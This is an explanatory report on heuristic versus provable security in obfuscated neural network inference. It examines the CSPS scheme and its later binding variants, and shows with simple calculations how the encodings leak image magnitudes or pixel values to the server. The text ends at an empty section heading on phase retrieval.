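# Heuristic and proven security in obfuscated neural network inference

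## Computing on data the server should not read

Private neural network inference means getting a prediction from a trained neural network that runs on someone else's computer, without letting the operator of that computer read the data. People rent computers for this because large networks are expensive to run, and renting normally means handing over the input in readable form. Researchers have proposed many ways to avoid this, some of which come with a mathematical proof about what the operator can learn. Others are much faster, but the evidence for their security is weaker, because it consists of failed attempts to attack them.

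For example, a clinic might train a network to classify photographs of skin and run most of it on a rented server. The client is a phone running the clinic's app. The phone generates random numbers, called the secret, and uses them to scramble the photo. It sends the scrambled photo, called the encoding, to the server, which runs its part of the network and returns a large array of numbers. The phone combines this array with the secret and runs a small network on the result to get the diagnosis.

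The server here holds the encoding, the weights (the trained parameters) of its own part of the network, every intermediate value it computes and the array it returns. It never receives the photo or the secret. The concern is a server that performs the computation correctly but also analyzes all the data it handles.

The result must be hidden along with the photo, because a server that could read "melanoma" in the array it returns would know the diagnosis. In *Deploying Convolutional Networks on Untrusted Platforms Using 2D Holographic Reduced Representations*, Alam, Raff and colleagues (2022) also want to hide what kind of task the network performs. Their scheme, Connectionist Symbolic Pseudo Secrets (CSPS), combines each image with a fresh random secret before sending it. They assume, as in the clinic example, that the client's side owns the model. In many commercial services, the provider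 owns the model and may want to keep the weights from the client as well.

### Three kinds of protection

Cryptographic protocols with security proofs let the server compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. With homomorphic encryption, the server works directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. With secure multiparty computation, the two sides exchange messages in several rounds without seeing each other's data.

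Another approach is trusted hardware, in which the server's processor decrypts the data only inside a sealed region of memory that is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. The network runs at close to normal speed, but the client has to trust the chip and its maker. *Meeting in the Middle* (2026), a paper on fitting encryption and AI inference to each other, cites TEE.fail, an attack in which Chuang and colleagues broke this kind of protection by inserting a device on the connection between processor and memory.

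Obfuscation, the subject of this report, uses little computation to transform inputs, outputs or internal values in a way that hides them, or is meant to, while still letting an ordinary network use them. CSPS is an obfuscation method.

The attraction is speed. According to *Fortytwo* (2025), a paper on distributed inference, a single homomorphically encrypted prediction with a miniature version of the image network ResNet-20 takes seconds to minutes, against microseconds without encryption. Alam and colleagues reported that CSPS ran about 5,000 times faster than the fastest cryptographic alternative they knew, a 2020 protocol called Delphi, and sent 18,000 times less data. Delphi needed 60 megabytes of extra communication to classify one image of 32 by 32 pixels. Those ratios describe the protocols of their time and are no guide to today's prices, but the economic argument behind them is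 simple enough. A client who owns the model can always run it at home. If the protected version costs the client more than that, there is no point in renting a server, and Alam and colleagues found this to be true of every earlier method they reviewed. With CSPS, the server took over at least 65% of the computation. (A client who does not own the model has no such fallback, so for that client a slow protocol may still be worth paying for.)

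The client gives up a proof of security. Alam and colleagues call their scheme's security "heuristic" and advise against using it where provable security is required. Judging how much the client loses requires a definition of what a proof would have to establish.

### The distinguishing game

An encoding can be insecure even if the server cannot recover the photo. Barak's *CS 127*, a set of lecture notes on cryptography, shows how several definitions of security based only on what an attacker cannot recover fail. If a definition requires only that the attacker cannot find the secret, it allows a scheme that draws a secret, ignores it and sends the photo in the clear. If it requires only that the attacker cannot recover a message chosen at random, it allows a scheme that hides half of the message and exposes the other half. Real messages are also not random. An attacker may already know that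 the message is either "yes" or "no" and want only to find out which. A server that knows it is handling skin photos is in a similar position, and a faint trace of the original could be enough.

Cryptographers therefore use a stricter test, the distinguishing game. The attacker picks two inputs, such as a photo of a harmless mole and a photo of a melanoma. The client chooses one by tossing a fair coin, encodes it with a fresh secret, and gives the attacker the encoding. The attacker, who knows how the encoding works, must guess which photo the client encoded. Random guessing is right half the time, so a higher success rate means the encoding carries some information about the input.

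The attacker's advantage measures how far the success rate lies above guessing, and papers define it in two ways. Suppose an attacker is right 69% of the time, whichever photo the client encoded. The first definition subtracts 50% from the success rate, which gives 0.19. The second takes how often the attacker answers "melanoma" when the photo shows melanoma (69%) and subtracts how often it gives that answer when the photo does not (31%), which gives 0.38. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, define both and note that the second is always twice the first, so an advantage of 0.38 in one paper and 0.19 in another may be the same result.

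An advantage of 0.19 is enormous by the standards of cryptography. A good cipher should leave an attacker with a negligible advantage, which Boneh and Shoup explain as one so small that it might as well be zero, such as 2<sup>−100</sup>. The advantage also grows with repetition. If the client sends nine encodings of the same photo, each with a fresh secret, and the attacker takes a majority vote over nine guesses, the attacker's success rate rises from 69% to about 89%. Clients have a reason to send several encodings, since Alam and colleagues found that averaging the predictions from up to ten encodings of one image recovers most of the accuracy lost to scrambling.

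*One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of the textbook Joy of Cryptography, justifies letting the attacker choose both inputs on the ground that outsiders nearly always have some influence over what people encrypt. A guarantee that holds for any inputs the attacker chooses also holds for all others, so there is no need to decide which inputs are realistic.

### The one-time pad

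One very simple scheme holds every attacker to exactly 50%. The one-time pad takes a message written in bits and a secret key of the same length, and combines them position by position with the operation XOR (written ⊕), which gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. Applying the same key again restores the message. Here are all the possible encodings of two different two-bit messages:

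| Key | Encoding of 01 | Encoding of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 10 |
| 01 | 00 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 00 |
| 11 | 10 | 01 |

Each column contains all four bit pairs once. If the client picks the key uniformly, meaning that all four keys are equally likely, then each encoding appears with probability 1/4 whichever message the client sent. An attacker who sees 11 can work out that the message was 01 if the key was 10, and 10 if the key was 01. Those two keys were equally likely, so the attacker still has only a 50% chance of guessing which of the two messages was sent.

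The same argument works for any length. For any *n*-bit message *m* and *n*-bit encoding *c*, the only key that turns *m* into *c* is *m* ⊕ *c*, and the client picks that key with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>. So every encoding is equally likely for every message. This property is called perfect secrecy, and its theory goes back to Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Formally, it requires that an attacker who sees the encoding and knows the message is one of *N* equally likely candidates cannot pick the right one with probability above 1/*N*. Barak proves that this is equivalent to the attacker winning the distinguishing game at most half the time for every pair of messages. The proof assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power.

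The guarantee depends on how the client handles the key, and small departures break it.

The key must be uniformly random. If each key bit is 1 with probability 0.6, an attacker can guess that a one-bit message is the opposite of its encoding and be right 60% of the time. Excluding the all-zeros key also leaks information. A client might exclude it because it leaves the message unchanged, but then no message ever encodes to itself, so an attacker who knows that the message is either 00 or 01 and sees the encoding 00 can conclude that the message is 01. The German Enigma machine never turned a letter into itself, and this flaw helped the Allies break the cipher.

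The key must also be as long as the message. If a one-bit key is repeated to cover a two-bit message, the only possible keys are 00 and 11. The message 00 then encrypts to 00 or 11, and 01 encrypts to 01 or 10. These sets do not overlap, so an attacker can always tell which of the two messages was encrypted. Barak shows that, however the key is stretched, if it is ten bits shorter than the message, an attacker can tell some pair of messages apart at least 99% of the time. The attack may need an infeasible amount of computation, so practical ciphers can use short keys and still be secure against attackers with limited computing power.

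The client must never use a key twice. If two encodings share a key, an attacker can XOR them together to cancel the key and obtain the XOR of the two messages. The Soviet Union reused one-time pads in the 1940s, and the American Venona project exploited the mistake to expose hundreds of agents.

These conditions are easier for a phone and a server to meet than for two spies. The same phone scrambles the photo and unscrambles the result, so it never has to share a key, and it can generate a long new one for each photo. But the server has to compute something useful from the scrambled photo. If it computes a linear function *f*, then *f*(*x* + *k*) − *f*(*k*) = *f*(*x*), so a client that has worked out *f*(*k*) in advance can add a mask *k* to the input and subtract *f*(*k*) from the result. Neural networks alternate linear steps with non-linear ones, for which this identity does not hold.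 An encoding that takes little computation and that an ordinary network can still process generally has to preserve some regularity of the image, which an attacker can also look for.

Alam and colleagues describe their method as a kind of "one-time pad" and correctly observe that infinitely many pairs of image and secret would produce any given encoding. This does not ensure perfect secrecy, which requires the candidate images to remain as likely as they were before the attacker saw the encoding, because some candidates may fit the encoding much better than others. They acknowledge in a footnote that their encodings are not uniformly random, which they call a key difference from a true one-time pad.

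All of this assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the scheme works. The rule comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. In the modern reading, only the key may be unknown to the attacker. A client can replace a leaked key quickly but would have to invent a new method to replace a leaked one. Keeping the method secret also prevents outside experts from examining it. A client that rents a server has to reveal much of the design anyway, because the server needs the design of the part it runs, which is most of the network.

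### What a failed attack shows

If an attacker wins 69% of the rounds in the distinguishing game against an obfuscation scheme, the best possible attacker must do at least as well, so the result gives a lower bound on the leak. A proof gives an upper bound. For example, it might establish that no attacker of a stated kind has an advantage above 0.05. If both results are reported for one scheme using the same convention, either the proof contains an error or the attack breaks one of the proof's assumptions. An attack that wins 50% of the rounds gives no lower bound above zero and no upper bound, because the best attacker might also be reduced to guessing or might win every time by a method that nobody has tried.

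The same asymmetry appears throughout privacy research. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no individual's data can change a result by much. The proof gives a worst-case limit on the leakage, and researchers also run attacks to see how much leaks in practice. Such an audit yields "an empirical lower bound" (*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, 2025). *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) notes that when researchers test whether a trained model reveals its training data, a failed attack shows only that this attack, under its assumptions, found nothing. It cites a European Data Protection Board opinion that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues more generally that watching a system fail can show that it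 is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure.

Allowing for ordinary sampling error, an attacker who wins 69 rounds out of 100 has a true success rate between about 60% and 78%. By the same arithmetic, an attack that wins 50 rounds out of 100 could still have a true rate of 58%, and a better attack might have a higher one. Brännvall and colleagues want privacy tests to state a detection limit, as laboratory tests do, meaning the smallest leak the test can reliably detect. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether an attack failed because the scheme is secure or because the test was too weak.

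Failed attacks still give some reason for confidence in a scheme if the attackers were skilled, knew the design and tried hard to break it. Heuristic security consists of reasons of this kind. Alam and colleagues attacked CSPS under conditions that favoured the attacker more than they thought realistic. They hoped that any later break would therefore require a scientific advance, but admitted that there might be attacks they had not identified. Such confidence has a poor record. The Vigenère cipher, published in the sixteenth century, was considered unbreakable for about three hundred years, until Charles Babbage broke it in 1854.

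A security proof covers only one precisely described situation. Joy of Cryptography notes that the proof for the one-time pad does not cover an attacker who tampers with the encoding, measures how long the computation took or monitors the processor's power consumption. Most proofs in cryptography also assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for any feasible computer, and the main evidence for such an assumption is that people have tried to solve the problem and failed. Confidence in a proved scheme therefore usually still depends partly on failed attacks. But many schemes can share one hard problem, which gives many researchers a reason to work on it over decades. A new obfuscation scheme rests on the assumption that this particular scheme is hard to break, and at first its designers may be the only people who have tested that assumption.

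## Binding an image to a random secret

CSPS takes its scrambling operation from vector symbolic architectures, a family of methods that represent concepts as long lists of numbers, or vectors, and combine them by arithmetic. Their central operation, binding, turns two vectors into one of the same length. *Learning with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Ganesan, Gao et al., 2021) gives the example of a vector for "a red cat and a blue dog", which is made by binding *red* to *cat* and *blue* to *dog* and adding the results. Unbinding the sum with *red* returns something close to *cat*.

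*A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) uses Tony Plate's definition of binding, which requires that the bound vector resemble neither of its inputs and that the binding can be undone. A client who wants to scramble an image needs the same two properties. In CSPS, the image takes the place of *cat* and the secret takes the place of *red*.

### Making the encoding

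Plate's method, Holographic Reduced Representations (HRR), binds vectors by circular convolution. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the image *x*. The secret *s* supplies the weights, which shift by one place for each new position and wrap around at the end:

(*x* ⊛ *s*)<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *s*<sub>*k*</sub> *x*<sub>(*j*−*k*) mod *d*</sub>

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. For example, if a row of four pixels has brightness values 9, 1, 2 and 4, and the secret is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), then the first number of the encoding is 0.5·9 + 0.5·4 + 0.5·2 − 0.5·1 = 7, and the whole encoding is (7, 6, 4, −1). To undo this, the client binds the encoding to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is the secret with its last three numbers in reverse order, and gets back (9, 1, 2, 4).

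Reversing the secret works only for certain secrets, and the Fourier transform explains why. It rewrites a vector or an image as a sum of waves and gives each wave a complex number, called a coefficient. The magnitude of the coefficient is the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the position of the peaks. Circular convolution amounts to multiplying the coefficients of the two vectors one by one, so unbinding has to divide by the coefficients of the secret. With F for the Fourier transform, F<sup>−1</sup> for its inverse and ⊙ for multiplication element by element, the formulas are:

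| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Binding | *x* ⊛ *s* = F<sup>−1</sup>(F(*x*) ⊙ F(*s*)) |
| Unbinding | *x* = (*x* ⊛ *s*) ⊛ *s*<sup>†</sup>, where *s*<sup>†</sup> = F<sup>−1</sup>(1 / F(*s*)) |
| Projection | π(*s*) = F<sup>−1</sup>(F(*s*) / \|F(*s*)\|) |

The division becomes inaccurate when a coefficient of the secret is close to zero, because it magnifies tiny rounding errors. Plate reversed the vector instead, which corrects the angles but leaves errors in the magnitudes. Ganesan and colleagues solved the problem with the projection, which divides every coefficient of a random vector by its own magnitude, so that all the magnitudes equal 1. The secret in the example has this property, with coefficients 1, −*i*, 1 and *i*. Dividing by such a coefficient changes only the angle, so the reversed vector is an exact inverse. They designed the projection to make HRR usable inside neural networks,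 without secrecy as a goal. In CSPS, a side effect of the projection is that the encoding preserves the magnitude of each of the image's coefficients, which the server can measure.

Alam and colleagues use the same formulas with a two-dimensional Fourier transform, so that the weighted sums run over both the rows and the columns of the image. One prediction then takes four steps:

1. The client draws a normally distributed random number for every number in the image (3,072 of them for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels) and projects the result to get the secret *s*.
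2. The client computes the encoding *x* ⊛ *s* and sends it to the server.
3. The server runs the main network *f*<sub>W</sub> on the encoding and returns the output *r*, an array of the same size as the image.
4. The client unbinds the output by computing *r* ⊛ *s*<sup>†</sup> and runs a small local network *f*<sub>P</sub> on the result to get the prediction.

The client draws a new secret for every prediction, so the server cannot collect many encodings and search for a single key that they share. Despite the comparison with a one-time pad, Alam and colleagues write, "We emphatically stress this is not strong encryption."

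### Getting the secret through the network

The last step works only if the server's network preserves the effect of the secret well enough for the client to remove it. A single convolutional layer does. It slides a small grid of weights *w* over the image and takes weighted sums, which is a convolution, and the order of convolutions does not matter. Apart from effects at the edges of the image, *w* ⊛ (*x* ⊛ *s*) = (*w* ⊛ *x*) ⊛ *s*, so unbinding gives *w* ⊛ *x*, the layer's output for the original photo. In effect, the client has added a convolutional layer with random weights to the front of the network.

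Real networks also have non-linear steps between the convolutions, and the identity fails at these steps. The network therefore has to learn during training to keep enough of the secret's structure for unbinding to be useful. Alam and colleagues suggest that it may learn this, and they rely on measured accuracy to confirm it.

The main network in CSPS is a U-Net, a design from medical imaging that shrinks an image through several stages and then expands it to its original size. The output has to match the secret in size, or the client could not unbind it. Residual networks with 50 layers were also tested. Their output is smaller, so an extra network shrank the secret to fit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photos in ten classes, the best of these alternatives reached 57.80% accuracy, against 78.21% for CSPS.

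Alam and colleagues conclude that the U-Net and the two-dimensional binding are both critical. Their tests support this for the U-Net but hardly for the binding. One of the residual networks scored worse with two-dimensional binding (49.32%) than with ordinary one-dimensional HRR (57.80%). They list no result for a U-Net with one-dimensional HRR, which would have shown how much the second dimension contributes.

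Making the output the same size as the input also conceals the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, the server returns 32 by 32 by 3 numbers. The client's local network reduces these to 2,048 numbers by convolution and pooling, then to ten class scores with three more layers.

### Keeping the answer out of the output

Binding scrambles the input, but the U-Net could still put the answer in its output in readable form. If it found some trace of melanoma in the encoding, it could mark the output accordingly, and the server could learn to recognize the mark. To discourage this, Alam and colleagues train the U-Net together with an adversary network, *f*<sub>A</sub>, which has the same design as the client's local network but must predict the class from the output *r* without the secret.

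For each training image, the procedure draws a new secret and computes two predictions, *f*<sub>P</sub>(*r* ⊛ *s*<sup>†</sup>) with the secret and *f*<sub>A</sub>(*r*) without it. The total error is the sum of the errors of the two predictions:

*L* = ℓ(*y*, *f*<sub>P</sub>(*r* ⊛ *s*<sup>†</sup>)) + ℓ(*y*, *f*<sub>A</sub>(*r*))

Here *y* is the true class and ℓ measures how far a prediction is from it. Training normally computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. The two small networks follow their gradients as usual. The adversary's gradient, however, changes sign before it reaches the U-Net, so the U-Net's weights change in the direction that makes the adversary worse. The U-Net also receives the normal gradient from the client's network, which trains it to keep information that can be recovered with the secret.

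The sign change comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which used it to train networks whose internal features help with classification but do not depend on which dataset an example comes from. A layer *R* makes the change. In the forward pass, it leaves values unchanged, so *R*(*x*) = *x*. In the backward pass, it multiplies gradients by −1, as if d*R*/d*x* = −**I**, where **I** is the identity matrix. No function satisfies both equations, but training software can apply each rule separately.

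After training, the owner discards the adversary, gives the U-Net to the server and keeps the small prediction network. The U-Net has learned to defeat only one adversary of one particular design, and another network trained later might find information that this adversary missed. The training also changes only the U-Net's output, so any class information in the encoding, which the server also holds, remains available.

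### Accuracy

Alam and colleagues tested CSPS on five image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and the other three contain photos of objects and animals. The comparison network has the same architecture but uses neither a secret nor gradient reversal, so the drop in accuracy is the combined effect of both.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Accuracy without secret | Accuracy with CSPS | Computation done by server |
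|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 10 | 98.80% | 98.51% | 74.24% |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 | 10 | 93.76% | 88.44% | 65.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 83.57% | 78.21% | 66.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 62.59% | 48.84% | 66.78% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 84 × 84 | 100 | 55.73% | 40.99% | 74.42% |

The loss is negligible on MNIST, about 5 percentage points on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and about 14 or 15 points on the two collections with 100 classes. CSPS could not handle the full ImageNet collection. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 86.17% even on its training images, so Alam and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of working with random secrets rather than to memorization of the training set. They add that an attacker, who has less information than the client, should find the encodings even harder. This intuition is reasonable, but an attacker does not have to use the same kind of network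 or solve the same problem.

Averaging the predictions from up to ten encodings recovers most of the lost accuracy because the errors caused by different secrets partly cancel. Alam and colleagues report that accuracy with the secret can reach 60% on CIFAR-100 and 51% on Mini-ImageNet, well above the accuracy from a single query.

However, averaging uses up the computational saving. The client has to run its local network once per query, and on CIFAR-10 that network accounts for about 34% of the total computation. Three queries therefore take the client about as much computation as running everything locally once, and ten take more than three times as much. If it ran everything locally, the client could use the network without a secret and get 83.57% accuracy from a single run. Alam and colleagues point out that ten queries sent together take less than ten times as long as one, because they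 share the communication delay and computers process batches efficiently, but the client still performs ten times as many operations. On these figures, averaging enough queries to recover most of the accuracy removes most of the saving.

### Speed against encryption

The secret adds only a few Fourier transforms to ordinary neural network code, and the client and server exchange a single round of messages. Alam and colleagues compared their method's speed with that of homomorphic encryption. The available software could not run their U-Net design under encryption, so they timed a much smaller encrypted network with one convolutional layer, heavy pooling and one final layer. This network was so small that its predictions were close to random guessing on every dataset except MNIST. They chose it to favor encryption, reasoning that any useful encrypted network would be slower.

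| Dataset | CSPS, all test images (seconds) | Small encrypted network, estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| SVHN | 12.4 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1 | 43.9 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 28.4 | no prediction within 24 hours |

Alam and colleagues describe encryption as 290 times slower, but their own times imply a much larger gap, from about 2,200 times on MNIST to about 17,400 times on CIFAR-100. The baseline is less favorable to encryption than its size suggests, because they did not time any of the earlier systems they cite, which combined specially designed networks with optimized encryption to classify CIFAR-10. The table shows how slowly general-purpose encryption software ran in 2022, not the best speed encryption could achieve.

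The comparison with Delphi, which gave the figure of about 5,000, is more informative because Delphi makes useful predictions. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) had already cut the delay per prediction 22-fold compared with the best earlier system. Later protocols handle large language models. *Maverick* (2026) hands over a model's linear operations while hiding the input, and generates text 10 to 12 times faster than a competing private system of the same period.

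### Other ways to bind

The rest of the scheme does not depend on circular convolution. Any binding will do if it produces an array of the same size and the client can undo it. Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024), in *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, kept the architecture and training procedure of CSPS and replaced only the binding. They compared HRR with four alternatives, where ÷ means division element by element:

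| Binding | Encoding of image *x* | Unbinding of output *r* | Numbers in the secret *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRR | F<sup>−1</sup>(F(*x*) ⊙ F(*s*)) | F<sup>−1</sup>(F(*r*) ÷ F(*s*)) | normal, centered on 0 |
| VTB | *V*<sub>*s*</sub>*x* | *V*<sub>*s*</sub><sup>T</sup>*r* | normal, scaled so that *s* has length 1 |
| MAP-C | *x* ⊙ *s* | *r* ⊙ *s* | uniform between −1 and 1 |
| MAP-B | *x* ⊙ *s* | *r* ⊙ *s* | −1 or 1 |
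| HLB | *x* ⊙ *s* | *r* ÷ *s* | normal, centered on −μ or μ |

Vector-derived transformation binding (VTB) arranges the *d* numbers of the secret in a √*d* × √*d* matrix and multiplies it by *d*<sup>1/4</sup>. The larger matrix *V*<sub>*s*</sub> has copies of this matrix along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so binding multiplies each group of √*d* neighboring numbers in the image by the same small random matrix. To unbind, the client multiplies by the transpose *V*<sub>*s*</sub><sup>T</sup>. The transpose of a random matrix is only roughly its inverse, so some noise remains.

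Multiply-Add-Permute (MAP) binds an image to a secret by multiplying each number in the image by the corresponding number in the secret, and unbinds it by multiplying by the secret again. In the binary version, MAP-B, binding flips the sign of about half the numbers in the image, and unbinding flips them back, which restores the image exactly. In the continuous version, MAP-C, the numbers in the secret lie between −1 and 1, and each number in the image comes back multiplied by the square of its corresponding secret number, so recovery is only approximate, as Schlegel and colleagues note.

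The 2024 paper introduces Hadamard-derived linear binding (HLB), which is derived from HRR but replaces the Fourier transform with the Hadamard transform, which uses only additions and subtractions. If the client applies a Hadamard transform to the inputs beforehand, the transforms cancel, leaving multiplication to bind and division to unbind. Binding and unbinding then each take a number of steps proportional to *d*, compared with *d* log *d* for HRR. Dividing by a number near zero would cause the same instability as in HRR, so the secret's values cluster around −μ and μ, away from zero.

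The accuracies for a single query were as follows, with the 2022 network without a secret for comparison:

| Dataset | No secret (2022) | HRR | VTB | MAP-C | MAP-B | HLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.80% | 98.51% | 98.44% | 98.46% | 98.40% | 98.73% |
| SVHN | 93.76% | 88.44% | 19.59% | 79.95% | 92.43% | 94.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.57% | 78.21% | 74.22% | 76.69% | 82.83% | 83.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.59% | 48.84% | 35.87% | 56.77% | 57.76% | 58.82% |
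| Mini-ImageNet | 55.73% | 40.99% | 45.81% | 52.22% | 57.91% | 59.48% |

HLB is the most accurate binding on every dataset, and MAP-B comes second on all but MNIST. VTB failed completely on SVHN. Its accuracy of 19.59% equals the share of test images that show the digit 1, so the network had probably learned to answer "1" every time.

On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, HLB beats the network without a secret. A random secret contains no information about the image, so the gain must come from the training. Constantly changing the secret may have made the network more robust, as random crops and rotations do, or the training runs of 2022 and 2024 may have differed in some other way. The HRR figures match those of 2022 exactly, which suggests that the 2024 paper reused them.

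These results also weaken the original argument for two-dimensional convolution, which was that a convolutional network can best preserve a secret that enters by convolution. Element-wise multiplication works better even though it has no such relationship with the network's layers. Alam and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that a simpler binding produces simpler gradients, which make training easier. Another possible reason is that multiplication leaves every pixel in its place, so outlines may survive for both the U-Net and an attacker to use. Alam and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that better accuracy is of no use if more information leaks, and that "CSPS security is heuristic, not guaranteed".

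## What the secret leaves visible

A one-time pad makes every encoding equally likely for every message, but CSPS does not. With HRR binding, the server can compute the exact magnitude of every frequency component in the image. With two of the later bindings, MAP-B and HLB, the image itself may be visible to the server. These results come from simple calculations on the published definitions, not from measurements on the released software.

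### Fourier magnitudes

Binding multiplies the image's Fourier coefficients by those of the secret, which all have magnitude 1, so the magnitudes do not change:

|F(*x* ⊛ *s*)| = |F(*x*)| ⊙ |F(*s*)| = |F(*x*)|

For a row of four pixels *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the four magnitudes are |*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*|, √((*a* − *c*)² + (*b* − *d*)²), |*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*|, and the second one again. Here are two such images, each encoded with two different secrets:

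| | Image (1, 0, 0, 0) | Image (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier magnitudes of the image | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, √2, 0, √2 |
| Encoding with secret (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Encoding with secret (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0, 0, −1) |
| Fourier magnitudes of either encoding | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, √2, 0, √2 |

The first secret only moves the pixels along by one place. The second changes them much more, but the magnitudes stay the same.

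An attacker who picks these two images in the distinguishing game therefore wins every round by computing the magnitudes of the encoding and checking which image they match. This gives the attacker the largest possible advantage, which is 0.5 or 1 depending on the definition. The same method works for any two images whose magnitudes differ by more than rounding error, as those of two different photographs nearly always do. Exceptions include an image and its copy rotated by 180 degrees, or an image and a copy shifted sideways so that pixels leaving one edge reappear at the other.

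An image's first coefficient is the sum of all its pixels, and the secret's first coefficient can only be 1 or −1. The numbers in the encoding therefore add up to the total brightness of the image or to its negative. In the earlier example, the pixels (9, 1, 2, 4) became (7, 6, 4, −1), and both rows add up to 16. If pixels are never negative, the server can recover the total by ignoring the sign. A two-dimensional transform handles the red, green and blue channels of a photo separately, so the server in the skin clinic would learn the average color of every photo.

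The comparison with a one-time pad does hold for the other half of the information, the angles of the coefficients. Binding adds the secret's angles to those of the image. If the client draws normally distributed numbers, as CSPS prescribes, the secret's angles are uniformly random and independent of each other, apart from the mirrored pairs that every real-valued image has. Adding a uniformly random angle hides the original angle perfectly, just as XOR with a uniformly random bit hides a bit. In one color of a 32 by 32 image, the 1,024 pixel values correspond to 514 different magnitudes, 510 angles and 4 signs. The server gets all the magnitudes and learns nothing about the angles or signs beyond what the magnitudes already imply. This holds however much computing power the server has, because two images with the same magnitudes produce exactly the same distribution of encodings.

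Alam and colleagues expected that sending several encodings of one image would not meaningfully weaken the protection. They are right that ten encodings reveal no more about the image than one does, since each has fresh random angles. They suggested that a worried client could mix the repeated encodings with other prediction tasks or with fake ones, but the server can still group them by their magnitudes. It can do the same months later if the client sends the same file again. It can also compute the magnitudes of a million public photographs and check whether a client has sent any of them.

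The released software appears to draw its secrets as the paper describes. The instructions in FutureComputing4AI's *CSPS* (2022), the public copy of the research code, include installing a library called hrr. According to its documentation, PyPI's *Holographic Reduced Representations*, the library draws vectors from a normal distribution and applies the projection for numerical stability. Without the projection, binding would multiply each magnitude by a random factor, and the server could only roughly estimate that magnitude from a single encoding.

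### Pixel magnitudes

MAP-B, MAP-C and HLB multiply each pixel by its own secret number, so the natural thing for an attacker to try is to ignore the signs. Suppose that four pixels have brightness 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and that μ = 1 for HLB:

| Binding | Secret | Encoding | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-B | −1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 0.2, −0.9, −0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 |
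| HLB | −1.02, 0.99, −0.98, 1.01 | 0, 0.198, −0.882, 0.505 | 0, 0.198, 0.882, 0.505 |
| MAP-C | 0.3, −0.7, 0.1, −0.9 | 0, −0.14, 0.09, −0.45 | 0, 0.14, 0.09, 0.45 |

With MAP-B, the absolute values are the original pixels. The server has the photo, and it needed no training data and no search for the secret. (Taking absolute values was also a step in the attack that broke InstaHide, an earlier scheme for hiding training images.)

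The image a server can recover from HLB is almost as close to the original. Alam and colleagues set the variance of HLB's secret numbers around −μ and μ to 1/*d*. For a small color photo, *d* is 3,072, so the standard deviation is about 0.018. About 95% of the recovered pixels are then within 4% of their true brightness if μ is 1, and within about 7% if μ is 0.5. A server that does not know μ gets the same picture with the overall brightness wrong.

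MAP-C hides the image better because its secret numbers vary much more in size. In the example, the brightest pixel ends up darker than two of the others. But black pixels stay black under all three bindings, and MAP-C's absolute values can never exceed the true brightness. Repeated queries make the prediction more accurate, but they also let the server restore the picture. If it receives ten encodings of one image, it can keep the largest absolute value for each pixel, which on average is 10/11, or 91%, of the true brightness.

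This assumes that brightness runs from 0 to 1. Many programs subtract a constant from the pixels before passing them to a network, which changes the result. If the client rescales the four pixels to run from −1 to 1, they become −1, −0.6, 0.8 and 0, and MAP-B leaves absolute values of 1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The server can then tell that the first pixel is black or white, the second has a brightness of 0.2 or 0.8, the third 0.1 or 0.9, and the fourth is exactly mid-gray. Only the sign, one bit per pixel, remains hidden, and because neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, an attacker could probably guess many of the signs region by region. In a black-and-white drawing, the gray pixels along the edges would trace the outline even without the signs. The instructions for the research code, FutureComputing4AI's *Hadamard-derived linear Binding (HLB)* (2024), specify the standard PyTorch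 copies of the datasets but not the scaling, so either leak is possible in those experiments.

VTB leaks differently because it reuses one random matrix for every group of √*d* numbers. In a square grayscale image read row by row, each group is one row. Identical rows therefore have identical encodings, and a blank row stays blank, which would reveal the height of a handwritten digit. In 2022, Alam and colleagues also tried an improved VTB with orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect. This makes unbinding exact but also preserves the length of every row and the angle between any two rows.

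The two most accurate bindings, HLB and MAP-B, also leave the most of the image visible. For pixels between 0 and 1, the HLB encoding contains the photo to within a few percent, whereas HRR at least hides the angles of the waves. Alam and colleagues concluded from clustering scores that HLB improved both accuracy and security, but the security claim cannot be right for such pixels.

### Phase retrieval

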